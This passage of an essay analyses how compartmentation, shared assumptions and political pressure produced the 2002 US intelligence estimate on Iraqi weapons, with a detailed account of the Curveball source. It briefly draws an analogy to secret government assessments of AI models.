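# Compartmentation and Missing Outside Challenge in the Iraq Weapons Intelligence Failure, and What They Imply for Secret Judgments About AI Models

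## The October 2002 estimate and how secret sources are handled

In October 2002, five months before a US-led coalition invaded Iraq, the US intelligence agencies issued a joint written judgment that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. A team that searched the country after the invasion found no substantial stockpiles and no revived nuclear programme, and two official inquiries then worked out how the agencies had reached their conclusions. The WMD Commission (2005), better known as the Robb-Silberman commission after its two chairs, wrote in its covering letter to President George W. Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction (WMD).

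Much of the evidence about Iraq's weapons was secret, and parts of it were withheld even from analysts who had to weigh it. The case is therefore relevant to other judgments that governments make from secret evidence, including the classified assessments of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that the US government began in 2026. Few people can check these assessments, by design, and a mistake in one might last as long as the mistakes about Iraq did.

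### What a National Intelligence Estimate is

A National Intelligence Estimate is the most authoritative written judgment that the US intelligence agencies produce together on a question of national security. The President's staff, members of Congress and military commanders can ask for one. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), the product of the first inquiry, gives the fullest public account of how the agencies make one. A national intelligence officer, a senior specialist at the National Intelligence Council, sets out the questions and oversees a draft. Experts from each agency comment on the draft and then meet to argue over the wording. An agency that fails to persuade the others can write a dissenting footnote. The draft usually goes next to a panel of outside experts, and last to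 a board of agency heads.

In 2002 the Director of Central Intelligence, George Tenet, chaired that board. He ran the CIA and also led the other agencies. Formally the findings were his: the other chiefs could dissent from them but had no power to outvote him. The agencies that matter most in the Iraq case are these:

- The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) collects mainly through human sources and analyses material of every kind. Its centre of weapons analysts goes by the acronym WINPAC.
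- The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) covers foreign militaries. Its human-source arm was the Defense HUMINT Service, HUMINT being short for human intelligence.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts communications, and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency works from satellite and aerial images.
- The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) analyses world events for the Secretary of State.
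- The Department of Energy has an intelligence office that can draw on the government's main store of nuclear expertise.

The Iraq estimate was rushed. Four members of the Senate committee asked for it in letters sent between 9 and 17 September 2002, as Congress prepared to debate a war. Tenet gave the order by 12 September, the first draft circulated on the 23rd, analysts from the agencies met for one day on the 25th, and the board approved the text on 1 October. Intelligence officers told the committee's staff that they would ideally take about three months for an estimate. To save time, they assembled the draft from existing papers and skipped the outside panel. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the Senate report, the agencies had never written an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons programmes, so they had none to update,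 and their last thorough joint assessment dated from December 2000. But most of the basic errors did not come from this haste. The Robb-Silberman commission found that the agencies had made them, and passed them on to policymakers, well before the estimate.

### From the source to the President

In a primer at the back of its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005), the commission described how information reaches policymakers. A collector, such as a CIA officer who meets an informant, writes a report of what he has learned, which is called raw intelligence. All-source analysts compare the report with intercepts, images, other informants' reports and public material, and write an assessment. This is called finished intelligence, and it is what policymakers normally read.

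At every step the reader is further from the source. The analyst has the collector's report and a short description of the informant, but seldom has direct access to the informant. Software searches the agencies' databases and gives each analyst a daily file of reports to read, so one informant's account can reach analysts in several agencies at once. The manager who approves the finished paper often has not read the raw reports behind it. Trainers at the CIA's school for analysts told the Senate committee's staff that a senior analyst's paper tends to be edited but not reviewed for substance. If no other agency has coordinated on the paper, one analyst's opinion can reach the President before any equally expert colleague has looked at it.

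Each morning the President receives a set of short articles called the President's Daily Brief. The commission reviewed the articles on Iraq's weapons and observed in its Iraq chapter, *Case Study*, that a series of articles on one topic feels like mounting confirmation even when they all rely on a single source.

### Why agencies hide their sources from each other

A security clearance means that the government trusts a person with secrets up to a certain level, but it does not give access to every file at that level. Under the need-to-know rule, someone who holds a secret shares it only with people whose work requires it. In compartmentation, the formal version of this rule, an agency limits certain information to named people or offices. For human sources, agencies most closely guard whatever could identify the source, such as his name, his job, or how he learned what he reports.

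Intelligence agencies have good reason to protect their sources' identities. A government that discovers a spy in its ranks may imprison or kill him. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames began selling secrets to Moscow in 1985, and the Soviet Union executed at least ten of the agents he betrayed. Iraq under Saddam Hussein also had a ruthless security service, and only a handful of his closest advisers knew about some of his decisions on weapons. With so few people informed, one accurate detail in a leaked report might have exposed an informant. Even if a source survives exposure, he can no longer supply intelligence, and his exposure may deter other potential sources.

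Some sources are run by a foreign intelligence service, known as a liaison service, which passes on their information but often does not give access to them. The liaison service has the same reasons to protect its sources as the receiving agency has to protect its own, and it can stop sharing if it thinks its partner is careless. When it withholds access, the receiving agency depends on it for source validation, which means checking that the informant is who he says he is, had the access to information he claims, and is reliable.

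A liaison service debriefed Curveball, the informant behind most of the estimate's judgment about biological weapons, and sent the results to the Defense HUMINT Service, which circulated almost 100 reports from him between January 2000 and September 2001. The liaison service would not let the Americans question him directly.

When an agency learns that a source invented his information, it can issue a fabrication notice to warn readers and recall the reports based on that information. Without a recall, the false reports stay in the databases, where an analyst may find them again.

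### What the agencies judged, and what was there

The government later declassified the main judgments of the estimate, *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002). The agencies rated their confidence in some of these judgments as high, moderate or low.

The standard of comparison is the Iraq Survey Group's work. According to Duelfer's *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*, the Secretary of Defense and the Director of Central Intelligence commissioned the group after the fall of Saddam to search for the weapons and investigate the programmes. It worked from May 2003 to September 2004. The table's postwar finding on drones and missiles is the commission's own summary.

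| Subject | Judgment of October 2002 | Confidence | Finding after the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Most agencies: Iraq is rebuilding its programme. It has no weapon yet but will probably have one by 2007 to 2009 | Moderate | Iraq made no attempt to rebuild after 1991, and its ability to do so decayed |
| Biological | Iraq has biological weapons and mobile plants for making them. Most of the programme is larger and more advanced than before the 1991 Gulf War | High | Iraq destroyed its weapons, and probably its remaining bulk agent, in 1991 and 1992. No evidence of mobile plants |
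| Chemical | Iraq has chemical weapons and is again making mustard, sarin, cyclosarin and VX. It probably holds 100 to 500 metric tons | High that Iraq has the weapons; none stated for the tonnage | No substantial stockpiles, and no credible sign of production after 1991 |
| Drones | Iraq is developing a drone "probably intended" to deliver biological agent | None stated | The drones were not for biological weapons |
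| Missiles | Iraq has missiles that exceed the UN's 150 km limit | High | Correct |

Two of these judgments were recent. Until the end of 2000 the agencies saw no firm evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme. Their view began to change in March 2001, when they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. Most agencies concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, but INR and the Department of Energy disagreed. In earlier estimates the agencies had written that Iraq could have biological weapons, but in October 2002 they wrote that Iraq "has" them. That change rested largely on Curveball.

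The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were for 81-millimetre artillery rockets. Iraq had insisted on very exact specifications for tubes bought abroad, yet just before the war it was accepting lower-quality tubes made at home for the same rockets. The group attributed this inconsistency mostly to bureaucratic muddle and to engineers' fear of their superiors. In spring 2003 coalition forces also captured two trailers that the CIA at first took for mobile biological weapons plants. The group concluded that they were almost certainly equipment for making hydrogen.

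The group found that the regime still had some interest in such weapons, but its findings fell far short of what the agencies had described. Saddam hoped to return to a nuclear programme once sanctions ended, and the Iraqi intelligence service continued small-scale biological work after 1996.

The agencies had high confidence that Iraq possessed chemical and biological weapons, yet in the same key judgments they admitted that they lacked specific information on many key aspects of Iraq's programmes and had little on the chemical stockpile. They also had high confidence that they were failing to detect parts of the programmes. It is hard to see how an unsuccessful search could have counted against that judgment. They had low confidence in their predictions about Saddam's behaviour, such as when he would use the weapons or whether he would share them with al-Qaeda.

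### The two inquiries

The Senate committee had seventeen members, nine Republicans and eight Democrats, with Pat Roberts as chairman and John D. Rockefeller IV as vice chairman. It opened its review in June 2003 and reported in July 2004. The agencies handed over about 15,000 pages at the start and more than 30,000 in response to later requests, and the staff interviewed over 200 people. The staff, many of them former analysts, tried to ignore what had come to light since the invasion until they had finished with the prewar material, to judge it as the agencies' analysts had seen it. They also asked specifically for intelligence that contradicted the agencies' conclusions, and received it in November 2003.

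The White House refused to let the committee see the President's Daily Briefs. The committee wrote that without them it could not fully determine whether the agencies' judgments had properly reached policymakers. It also left several questions for a second phase, including whether officials' public statements about Iraq had matched the intelligence.

Bush set up the Robb-Silberman commission in February 2004 (Arms Control Association, *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence*), and it reported on 31 March 2005. Charles Robb was a former Democratic senator and Laurence Silberman a Republican-appointed appeals court judge. The other seven members were Senator John McCain, the former judge Patricia Wald, the university presidents Richard Levin and Charles Vest, and three former senior defence or intelligence officials: Henry Rowen, Walter Slocombe and William Studeman. Colby and Baker (2014), who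 both served on the staff, describe the membership as balanced between the parties, but it was less balanced between insiders and outsiders. The commission's appendix, *Biographical Information for Commissioners and List of Commission Staff*, lists Studeman as a former head of the NSA and deputy head of the CIA, and Rowen as a former chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body that produces the estimates.

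The commission saw more than the senators had. It had access to every document the agencies had used to reach their judgments, and to the articles on Iraq's weapons in the President's Daily Brief. The public version of its report omits two chapters, one on Iran and North Korea and one on covert action, along with shorter classified passages. Bush did not ask the commission to establish whether Iraq had the weapons, which was the Iraq Survey Group's job, and he did not authorise it to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence they received.

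Neither the 2004 Senate report nor the commission's report covers what the administration did with the estimate. Kerr (2004), in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*, noted that Vice President Dick Cheney had asserted before the estimate existed that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and that Congress, not the administration, had asked for the estimate. The two reports are strong evidence about how the agencies went wrong, but much weaker evidence about how much their error affected the decision to go to war.

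The inquiries largely agreed about the agencies themselves. The Senate committee found that most of the major judgments in the estimate either overstated the underlying intelligence or were not supported by it. The commission called the agencies' performance a major intelligence failure, both because the assessments were wrong and because of how the agencies made them and presented them to policymakers.

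The commission also conceded in *Case Study* that Saddam had used chemical weapons, had hidden programmes before and had obstructed UN inspectors, and that other countries' intelligence services suspected him too. It did not fault the agencies for starting from the hypothesis that he still had such weapons, or for failing to learn what only a few Iraqis knew. It said they should have been "less wrong" and more candid about what they did not know. The commission argued that an estimate openly based on Iraq's past conduct would still have been mistaken but far easier to defend. Instead, the agencies offered secret reporting as confirmation, and much of that reporting was close to worthless.

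Correction was slow, as the recall of Curveball's reports came about nineteen months after the estimate. In the timeline below, the date of the UN statement on the Niger documents comes from Kerr, and most of the rest comes from the commission and the Senate committee.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2000 | The Defense HUMINT Service begins to circulate Curveball's reports |
| March 2001 | The agencies learn that Iraq is seeking high-strength aluminium tubes |
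| May 2002 | The Defense HUMINT Service issues a fabrication notice on another source, linked to the exile group the Iraqi National Congress, but does not recall his report. Analysts use it again from July |
| 1 October 2002 | The board of agency heads approves the estimate |
| 5 February 2003 | Secretary of State Colin Powell presents the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council. Nobody has told him about the fabrication notice or about doubts within the CIA over Curveball |
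| March 2003 | On the 7th the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency tells the Security Council that documents about an Iraqi purchase of uranium from Niger are forgeries. The invasion begins about two weeks later |
| April 2003 | The CIA recalls three reports based on the Niger documents |
| May 2004 | The CIA formally declares Curveball's reporting fabricated and recalls it |

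## Rival explanations of the failure

People who have studied the Iraq estimate largely agree on what the agencies got wrong, but they disagree about why. Some blame secrecy, which kept facts that would have exposed the error from people who could have used them. Others blame assumptions that nearly all analysts shared, and think more information would have changed few minds. Critics of the Bush administration blame political demand from a White House that wanted a case for war. Most writers give some weight to all three explanations, but each calls for a different remedy. Wider access to secret files would do little for analysts who already agree with each other, and neither that nor fresh thinking would help much if officials listened to only one answer.

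### Closed channels

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reached seven overall conclusions about the weapons, and two of them concern information that did not reach the people who needed it. The committee found that the CIA protected its Iraqi sources so well that most analysts who legitimately needed some of the sources' information never received it. It thought that the agencies gave too much weight to the risk of sharing a report and too little to the risk of leaving analysts uninformed. That bias is understandable, because a leak does quick and visible harm, while the harm from an uninformed judgment comes later and is hard to blame on anyone.

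George Tenet's several jobs made things worse. He led both the CIA and the other intelligence agencies, advised the President, and had a duty to protect sources and methods. His own agency therefore controlled much of the secret reporting and the main route to the White House. CIA analysts wrote the President's Daily Brief and CIA officers presented it, so an agency that disagreed with the CIA had to trust the CIA to describe the disagreement fairly. Tenet told the committee's staff that he did not expect to hear of a dissent until the agencies met to coordinate an estimate, so analysts could argue for years without the President learning of it. The committee concluded that the CIA had abused its position in several significant instances.

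In *Case Study*, the Robb-Silberman commission reported that officers who ran sources told analysts too little about them, and that analysts failed to tell those officers which sources they were relying on. The CIA's operations directorate, where some officers distrusted Curveball, did not know how heavily the agency's analysts depended on him. Liaison services sometimes held back crucial details because they feared American leaks.

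The general argument is older than the Iraq case. In 1997 a federal commission on government secrecy, chaired by Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, described secrecy as a form of regulation whose extent citizens cannot see, and warned that too much of it leaves policymakers badly informed. Moynihan's favourite example was the Soviet economy, which he believed the CIA had overestimated for decades, partly because too few outsiders could check the figures.

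A common objection is that other countries' intelligence services made the same mistake about Iraq, so American secrecy can hardly be the cause. But services share reports without naming the sources, so several may rely on one informant without knowing it, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation. The Robb-Silberman commission gave this as one reason Western services seemed so unanimous.

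The explanation accounts less well for people who had the information and kept their view. CIA operations officers passed signs of trouble with Curveball to the agency's own analysts, but the commission reported that the analysts' belief in him "remained unshaken".

### Shared assumptions

The commission contrasted the Iraq failure with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Before those attacks, each agency had a little of the relevant information and none had all of it, so reformers proposed new centres to combine it. On Iraq, the commission wrote, the problem was that "most analysts were thinking the same thing". They already had a clear view, and they either forced new evidence to fit it or discarded that evidence.

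Analysts' belief that Iraq had hidden weapons came from experience. In November 1990 the agencies judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that it had hidden a large programme and had been much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected. The agencies then depended heavily on UN inspectors, and when the inspectors left in 1998, they had no human source of their own inside Iraq reporting on the weapons. Analysts expected Saddam to use the inspectors' absence to start again. According to the commission, this reasonable hypothesis became a presumption, and analysts came to require evidence that Iraq did *not* have the weapons.

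The presumption also affected what the agencies collected. The Senate committee found that the guidance to human-source collectors covered how much Iraq was making and where it hid the weapons, but never whether it had any. If a source denied that the programmes existed, analysts and collectors assumed he was lying or did not know. When Iraq bought goods through front companies, analysts took this as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq bought innocent goods the same way. Nobody set up a red team, a group whose job is to argue against the prevailing judgment. The vice chairman of the National Intelligence Council told the committee's staff that outside experts would only have been an "amen chorus", because none of them held a different view.

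The judgment about chemical weapons rested on little evidence. Satellite images from the spring of 2002 showed a particular kind of tanker truck. Analysts took the truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons, then interpreted the activity around it as the movement of chemical weapons, and from that concluded that Iraq had resumed production and added to its stocks within the past year. At each step they dropped the doubts from the previous step, a fault that both inquiries call layering. After the war, the agency responsible for the images looked again and concluded that the activity was unrelated to chemical weapons.

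A senior chemical analyst told the commission that the chemical specialists had been drifting towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical weapons programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons pushed them back, because they reasoned that if Iraq was making and hiding one kind of weapon, it was probably doing the same with the other. Most people would find that inference sensible, but it meant that a fabrication that better access might have exposed also raised confidence about chemical weapons, for which Curveball was not the source.

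Jervis (2010), in *The Iraq WMD Intelligence Failure*, took this argument furthest. Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, had earlier studied, for the CIA, its failure to see that the Shah of Iran was in danger. He disagreed with the Senate committee's diagnosis of "group think", the psychologist Irving Janis's term for when members of a group conform to what they take to be its consensus. Jervis objected that Janis was describing small, close-knit groups, whereas many Iraq analysts worked more or less alone or in large teams with changing members, and they argued bitterly over particular pieces of evidence.

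Jervis argued that they agreed on the main point because it was by far the most plausible reading of what they knew. Saddam's record supported it, he had the money and technicians to rebuild, and he had no other apparent reason to obstruct inspectors. In fact, Saddam wanted Iran and his domestic enemies to think that he might have the weapons, while he tried to get the UN to lift its sanctions on the ground that he did not. His scientists would not account for some missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of his palaces and feared his anger. Jervis doubted that so strange an explanation would have persuaded anyone before the war. He noted that nobody had proposed anything close to it, not even opponents of the war or analysts in the Arab world.

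Jervis concluded that better analysis would have made the estimate less certain without reversing it. He thought the evidence was good enough to win a civil suit against Saddam, but the agencies wrote as if it were good enough for a criminal conviction. In a better estimate, analysts would have separated what the reports showed from what they inferred from Saddam's past, and considered what evidence was missing. For instance, the agencies had no evidence that Iraq was looking for centrifuge parts other than the tubes, or that anyone had taken the safety measures that mobile germ factories would need. Jervis thought that even the dissenters differed from the majority mainly in what they found likely. INR, for example, dismissed the reports of a uranium purchase from Niger because it did not believe that Iraq would risk a deal that others were bound to discover.

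Nobody can test this claim directly because it concerns an estimate that no one wrote. Even if it is true, a senator deciding how to vote in October 2002 would have had a very different document if the analysts had written "probably" and admitted how thin the evidence was. Jervis himself doubted that reluctant Democrats, members of Britain's Labour Party and Colin Powell would have supported the war if they had been better informed, although he thought Bush would have wanted it anyway.

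### Political demand

Paul Pillar and Joshua Rovner put much more of the blame on policymakers. Pillar, the national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, argued in a 2006 *Foreign Affairs* article that the administration had used intelligence to justify a decision it had already made. He wrote that analysts could tell which findings their readers would welcome, and that the wish to lean toward those findings is strong even when it is unconscious.

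Rovner (2011), in *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark*, distinguishes direct politicisation, in which officials bully analysts into giving the answer they want, from indirect politicisation, in which they signal which answers they would like and what will follow from giving them or not. Rovner thinks the pressure on Iraq analysts was indirect. Analysts had long suspected that Saddam was holding on to a small quantity of weapons, but until mid-2002 they were candid about how little they knew. That summer, officials who had tolerated disagreement began asking the same questions repeatedly, and the assessments they received grew more ominous. No earlier estimate had put Iraq's chemical stock above 100 tons. The October estimate raised the upper limit to 500, based on the size of the stock before the Gulf War rather than on new information. Three days later the CIA published an unclassified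 white paper that left out phrases such as "we judge" and played down disagreements between agencies.

Rovner found the same pattern in Britain, where secrecy helped to persuade. Staff in Tony Blair's office knew that there were gaps in the intelligence behind the dossier they published in September 2002. One of them suggested advertising that its unsupported assertions came from intelligence, which would let readers assume that the full file was stronger than the part they saw. According to a senior American military intelligence officer quoted by Jervis, hearing Vice President Dick Cheney say that he was sure had a similar effect inside the system, because with so much compartmentation, a man that senior had probably seen things the analysts had not. Political pressure and closed channels worked together here, because someone who cannot see the whole file has reason to defer to someone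 who might have seen it.

Publication also made the judgments harder to revise, because the agencies could then change their minds only by publicly admitting they had been wrong. Rovner thinks this is why neither American nor British analysts seriously reconsidered when inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002 and found no active programmes.

The best argument that political demand skewed the estimates is the timing of the change in them. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the agencies agreed in early 2002 that they had no direct evidence of any remaining chemical or biological weapons, although some stocks might survive. The Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) says that the change in the estimates suggested undue influence but did not prove it. It also lists unusual features of the period, including Cheney's repeated visits to CIA headquarters, officials' demands to see raw intelligence,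 the speed at which the agencies wrote the estimate, the number of dissents in it, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees set up in the Defense Department. In *You Can't Handle the Truth*, Cirincione (2005) asked why poor management and poor technique should have skewed the estimates only in 2002, when the same managers and methods had produced more cautious and more accurate ones from 1998 to 2001.

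### The evidence on pressure

Both inquiries looked for political pressure and found no sign that it had altered the judgments. The Robb-Silberman commission questioned the analysts in detail, and all of them said that political pressure had never caused them to change a judgment. The CIA's ombudsman for politicisation had reached the same conclusion after confidential interviews in a formal inquiry that began in November 2003. He thought the Iraq analysts had worked under more pressure than any others in the CIA's history, but he meant the pressure of having to produce so much, for so long, for such senior people.

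The dispute is partly about what counts as pressure. The commission held that officials are entitled to probe an assessment, even if their motive is dislike of its conclusions or a wish to support a policy. Rovner treats repeated questioning of this kind as indirect politicisation. The commission and Rovner could therefore agree on what happened in the meetings and still disagree about whether anyone politicised the intelligence.

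The commission's evidence is also more mixed than its verdict. Analysts at WINPAC, the CIA's weapons centre, said managers there rewarded judgments that fitted the consensus and discouraged others. An analyst from the Department of Energy denied that there was political pressure, but added that the department "did not want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme. The national intelligence officer for the Near East and South Asia, the post that Pillar held, described a general climate in which analysts increasingly saw war as inevitable. But he also said he did not see how they could have reached a different conclusion with the intelligence they had.

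Cirincione emphasised the cases of two analysts whom WINPAC forced out after they called for reassessments in late 2003. One had argued that Curveball was a fabricator. According to that analyst, managers were slow to change their position because they worried about how it would look to the CIA's leadership and "downtown", which Cirincione took to mean the White House. He interpreted this as politics, whereas the commission interpreted it as bad management. Because the episode took place after the invasion, it helps to explain why the CIA took so long to admit the error, but is much weaker evidence about how the estimate came to be wrong.

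Interviews are a poor way to find out about pressure, because an analyst who gave in may not want to say so or may not know it. Jervis quotes an exchange in which a Senate interviewer said the staff could not find any of the people who supposedly felt pushed. Richard Kerr, who led one of the CIA's internal reviews, replied, "Maybe they are wiser than to come talk to you." The commission's mandate did not cover policymakers' use of intelligence, so it interviewed several policymakers only to learn how the agencies had reached and communicated their judgments. Cirincione complained that the public still did not know what had happened in Cheney's meetings at the CIA.

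Jervis began by suspecting politicisation and changed his mind, mostly because of four comparisons:

- Intelligence services in countries that opposed the war also believed that Iraq had active programmes.
- The administration pressed hard for evidence that Saddam was working with al-Qaeda, and the agencies did not give way.
- The State Department and the Air Force are closer to policy than the CIA is, but their intelligence offices dissented on some of the weapons judgments.
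- The estimates under President Clinton were closer to those of 2002 than to the truth, and much of the later change followed new reports, such as Curveball's from 2000 and those on the tubes from 2001.

Pollack makes a similar point about dates in *Spies, Lies, and Weapons*. At the end of the 1990s, the agencies came to believe that Saddam was aggressively pursuing such weapons. Clinton was then trying to broker peace between Israel and the Palestinians and hardly wanted to hear of a growing Iraqi threat.

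These comparisons are strong evidence that pressure did not create the belief, but weaker evidence that it did not add to the certainty the agencies expressed in October 2002. By then Curveball's last reports were a year old and the argument over the tubes had been running since the spring of 2001, so new information cannot easily explain all of the increase in certainty that autumn. The commission suggests that the coming war also affected the estimate in a way that did not require anyone to ask for a particular answer. Analysts knew that American troops might soon face whatever weapons Saddam had, so they leaned towards the worst case without telling their readers. Jervis accepts that the political climate encouraged excessive certainty. On this evidence, politics probably explains some of the confidence in the estimate but not much of the underlying belief.

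The case for political influence is stronger for the months after the estimate. Neither government's agencies reassessed their judgments when the inspectors found nothing. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, repeated his earlier conclusion, which he called a conjecture, that by the end of 2002 American intelligence officers saw that war was coming whatever they wrote and essentially stopped doing serious and unbiased work.

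### What officials said: the 2008 Senate report

The Senate committee examined policymakers' conduct in the second phase of its inquiry, which it did not finish until 5 June 2008. Crail reports in *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe* that the committee compared hundreds of prewar intelligence papers with five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Powell, and with other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and March 2003. It sorted the statements roughly as follows.

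| What officials said | How it compared with the intelligence |
|---|---|
| Iraq has weapons of mass destruction | Supported |
| Iraq can produce them, and is developing drones | Broadly supported, but officials sounded more certain than the agencies did |
| Iraq runs underground weapons facilities that conventional air strikes cannot destroy | Not supported |
| Saddam is prepared to give such weapons to terrorists to attack the United States | Contradicted |

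John D. Rockefeller, by then the committee's chairman, was harsher. In a statement that the Federation of American Scientists reproduced in *Senate Committee Issues Reports on Pre-War Iraq Intel*, he said the administration had repeatedly presented intelligence as fact when it was "unsubstantiated, contradicted, or even non-existent". The committee approved the report ten to five. Four Republicans objected that the majority had refused to review statements from the Clinton years and had not let the officials concerned respond.

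The report is about how officials used intelligence, and it does not settle why the intelligence was wrong. Jervis had argued that distorting intelligence is a substitute for politicising it, since officials would not need to distort it if the agencies had already given them what they wanted. The claim about terrorists fits his argument well. On the weapons themselves, officials mostly did not have to go far beyond the estimate, which could mean that the agencies had yielded to pressure or that they had held the same view all along.

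Crail notes that the committee raised, but did not pursue, a concern about selective declassification. The executive branch can declassify intelligence when it chooses, so it can publish the secret reports that help its case and withhold the rest, and the public cannot know what is missing.

### Where the explanations part

Three factual questions separate the explanations, because each gives a different answer to them.

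| Question | Closed channels | Shared assumptions | Political demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would access to the source have helped? | Yes. Analysts who met Curveball, or read the doubts about him, would have dropped his claims | Only somewhat. Many would have explained the doubts away, and the rest would have written a more cautious version of the same judgment | Not much. Analysts might have learned the truth, but managers would have been slow to pass it up |
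| Why did dissent fail? | Dissenters lacked key facts, or their views never reached policymakers | Dissenters accepted the main premise and argued only over parts of it | Officials did not want to hear it, and analysts knew that |
| Would outsiders have done better? | Yes, if they could see the secret evidence; otherwise no | Only if they started from a different premise or gathered evidence of their own | Yes, if they did not answer to the administration, even with the same evidence |

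The first question is the easiest to check, because some people in the government knew of the doubts about Curveball before the war. The closed-channels explanation is stronger if they generally stopped trusting him, and weaker if they kept treating him as reliable. In the second case, it also matters whether they believed him or were afraid to say otherwise.

Evidence from outsiders is harder to interpret. Foreign services whose governments opposed the war made the same error, but this is weaker evidence against political demand as the explanation than it first appears. Those services had been exchanging reports with the Americans, often without knowing where the reports came from, so they did not reach their conclusions fully independently. The most informative outsiders would be people with evidence of their own and no stake in the administration's policy.

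## Curveball: an informant the CIA could not question

Curveball's case is a good test of how much access to a source matters, because different people knew different amounts about him. His German handlers questioned him for about twenty months. The CIA's weapons analysts never met him but saw several warnings about him. Analysts at other agencies neither met him nor saw the warnings.

### An asylum seeker's story

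Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer in his late twenties who flew to Munich on a tourist visa in November 1999 and asked for asylum. CBS News later identified him as Rafid Ahmed Alwan (Prados, 2007, *The Record on Curveball*). He told immigration officials that he had embezzled Iraqi government money and would face prison or worse at home. He then changed his story at a refugee centre near Nuremberg, saying he had led a team that equipped trucks to brew biological weapons. Much of the public account of this period comes from *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'*, a 2005 Los Angeles Times investigation for which reporters interviewed about 30 current and former intelligence officials and other experts, including five senior officials of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service.

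The BND gave him two case officers and a team of chemists, biologists and other experts. It refused to let Americans question him, saying at different times that he would not talk to them and that he spoke no English. His account therefore reached Washington through intermediaries. He spoke in Arabic and English, and later partly in German. The BND summarised the interviews in German, and a DIA team in Munich translated the summaries into English and wrote its own. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence received 95 of the resulting reports. CIA artists also made detailed drawings from his rough sketches, which analysts then studied.

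The reports described seven mobile plants, one of which had begun production in 1997. Curveball said he had helped to assemble a plant at Djerf al-Nadaf, a cluster of warehouses southeast of Baghdad, and that an accident in 1998 had killed twelve workers. Analysts found this easy to believe. UN inspectors had long suspected that Iraq might be making germs in vehicles. In 1994, acting on an Israeli tip, they had stopped some ice-cream trucks in Baghdad but found only ice cream. An INR analyst told the Senate committee's staff that American specialists already thought biological weapons programmes worldwide were moving towards smaller, mobile plants, and called this a "built-in bias".

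Accounts still differ on how much Curveball claimed to have seen himself. Colin Powell described him to the UN Security Council as an eyewitness who had been present at production runs and at the site of the accident. The BND officials told the newspaper that he had only tested equipment, had visited just one of the sites, and had heard of the accident as a rumour. An officer of the Defense HUMINT Service wrote something similar to the Senate committee in December 2003, but the service withdrew the statement a month later, and the officer said he had misread some reports in his haste. The Robb-Silberman commission did not interview the Germans and accepted that Curveball had claimed to be there when the accident happened.

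The Germans had an obvious reason to distance themselves from Powell's speech, so their version is not conclusive. But Robin Butler, who led Britain's inquiry into its prewar intelligence, told the newspaper that incomplete BND reports had led the British to assume the trucks could make weapons-grade agent. Curveball had described only a liquid slurry. Part of the error may therefore have come from translation and summary, and a short conversation with him could have corrected that part.

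### A validation that nobody carried out

Two groups share the work of validating a source. Analysts can judge whether an account is consistent and technically plausible. Officers who deal with the informant, or with his handlers, have to check his access, his motives, and whether a hostile service controls him.

The Defense HUMINT Service did not attempt its half of the validation. One of its officials told the commission's staff that the service was just a "conduit" for the material and that validation was the analysts' job. On this view, if the analysts believed the information, the source was valid. The commission rejected this in *Case Study*, pointing out that CIA operations officers routinely try to assess even sources they cannot meet. In February 2003 a CIA office raised concern that nobody had vetted Curveball. A division chief at the Defense HUMINT Service wrote to a subordinate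 that he was "shocked" at the suggestion that Curveball might be unreliable. The subordinate complained that the CIA was "up to their old tricks" in a reply that went to the agency by mistake.

Early in 2000, WINPAC's analysts compared Curveball's account with earlier reports and satellite images and found it plausible. Imagery specialists located buildings at the places he had named. The analysts counted this as corroboration, although one CIA analyst told the Senate staff that the images showed no trace of the plants. American contractors replicated his design and found that it worked. In 2006 Milton Leitenberg, a biological weapons expert at the University of Maryland, asked what the contractors had done and whether they had produced any agent. FAS's *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* describes these questions as unanswered. The contractors' work could show only that such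 a plant was possible, and an engineer who knew some of the sites could have passed all of these tests without having seen a biological weapon.

The two governments also reassured each other. BND officials told the Los Angeles Times that their American colleagues had said many times that three or four other sources confirmed Curveball's story. Those sources had serious problems of their own. The Americans cited the BND's official view that he was reliable.

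### Warnings before the estimate

The first warning came in May 2000, when the BND let one American meet Curveball. The American was a Defense Department employee on loan to the CIA, and a doctor according to the newspaper. He was there to find out whether Curveball's blood showed signs of exposure to a biological agent, or of vaccination against one, as Curveball's story of the accident implied. The BND introduced him as a German, and he kept quiet because his German was poor. The tests were inconclusive, but he noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, contrary to what the BND had said. He also suspected, though he admitted he could not support it, that the officer debriefing Curveball "had fallen in love with his asset" and believed every word.

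He passed on these impressions informally, and WINPAC's biological analysts knew that he thought Curveball might be an alcoholic. Early in 2001 the CIA learned that the BND considered Curveball "out of control" and could not find him. Curveball largely stopped cooperating that year, after Germany granted him asylum.

Curveball's drinking and disappearances did not show that he was lying, and the commission acknowledged that the early signs suggested unstable behaviour more than a lack of credibility. More direct evidence against his story came in 2001, when two foreign services pointed out that satellite images of Djerf al-Nadaf showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. According to the newspaper, the images dated from 1997, when he claimed to be working there.

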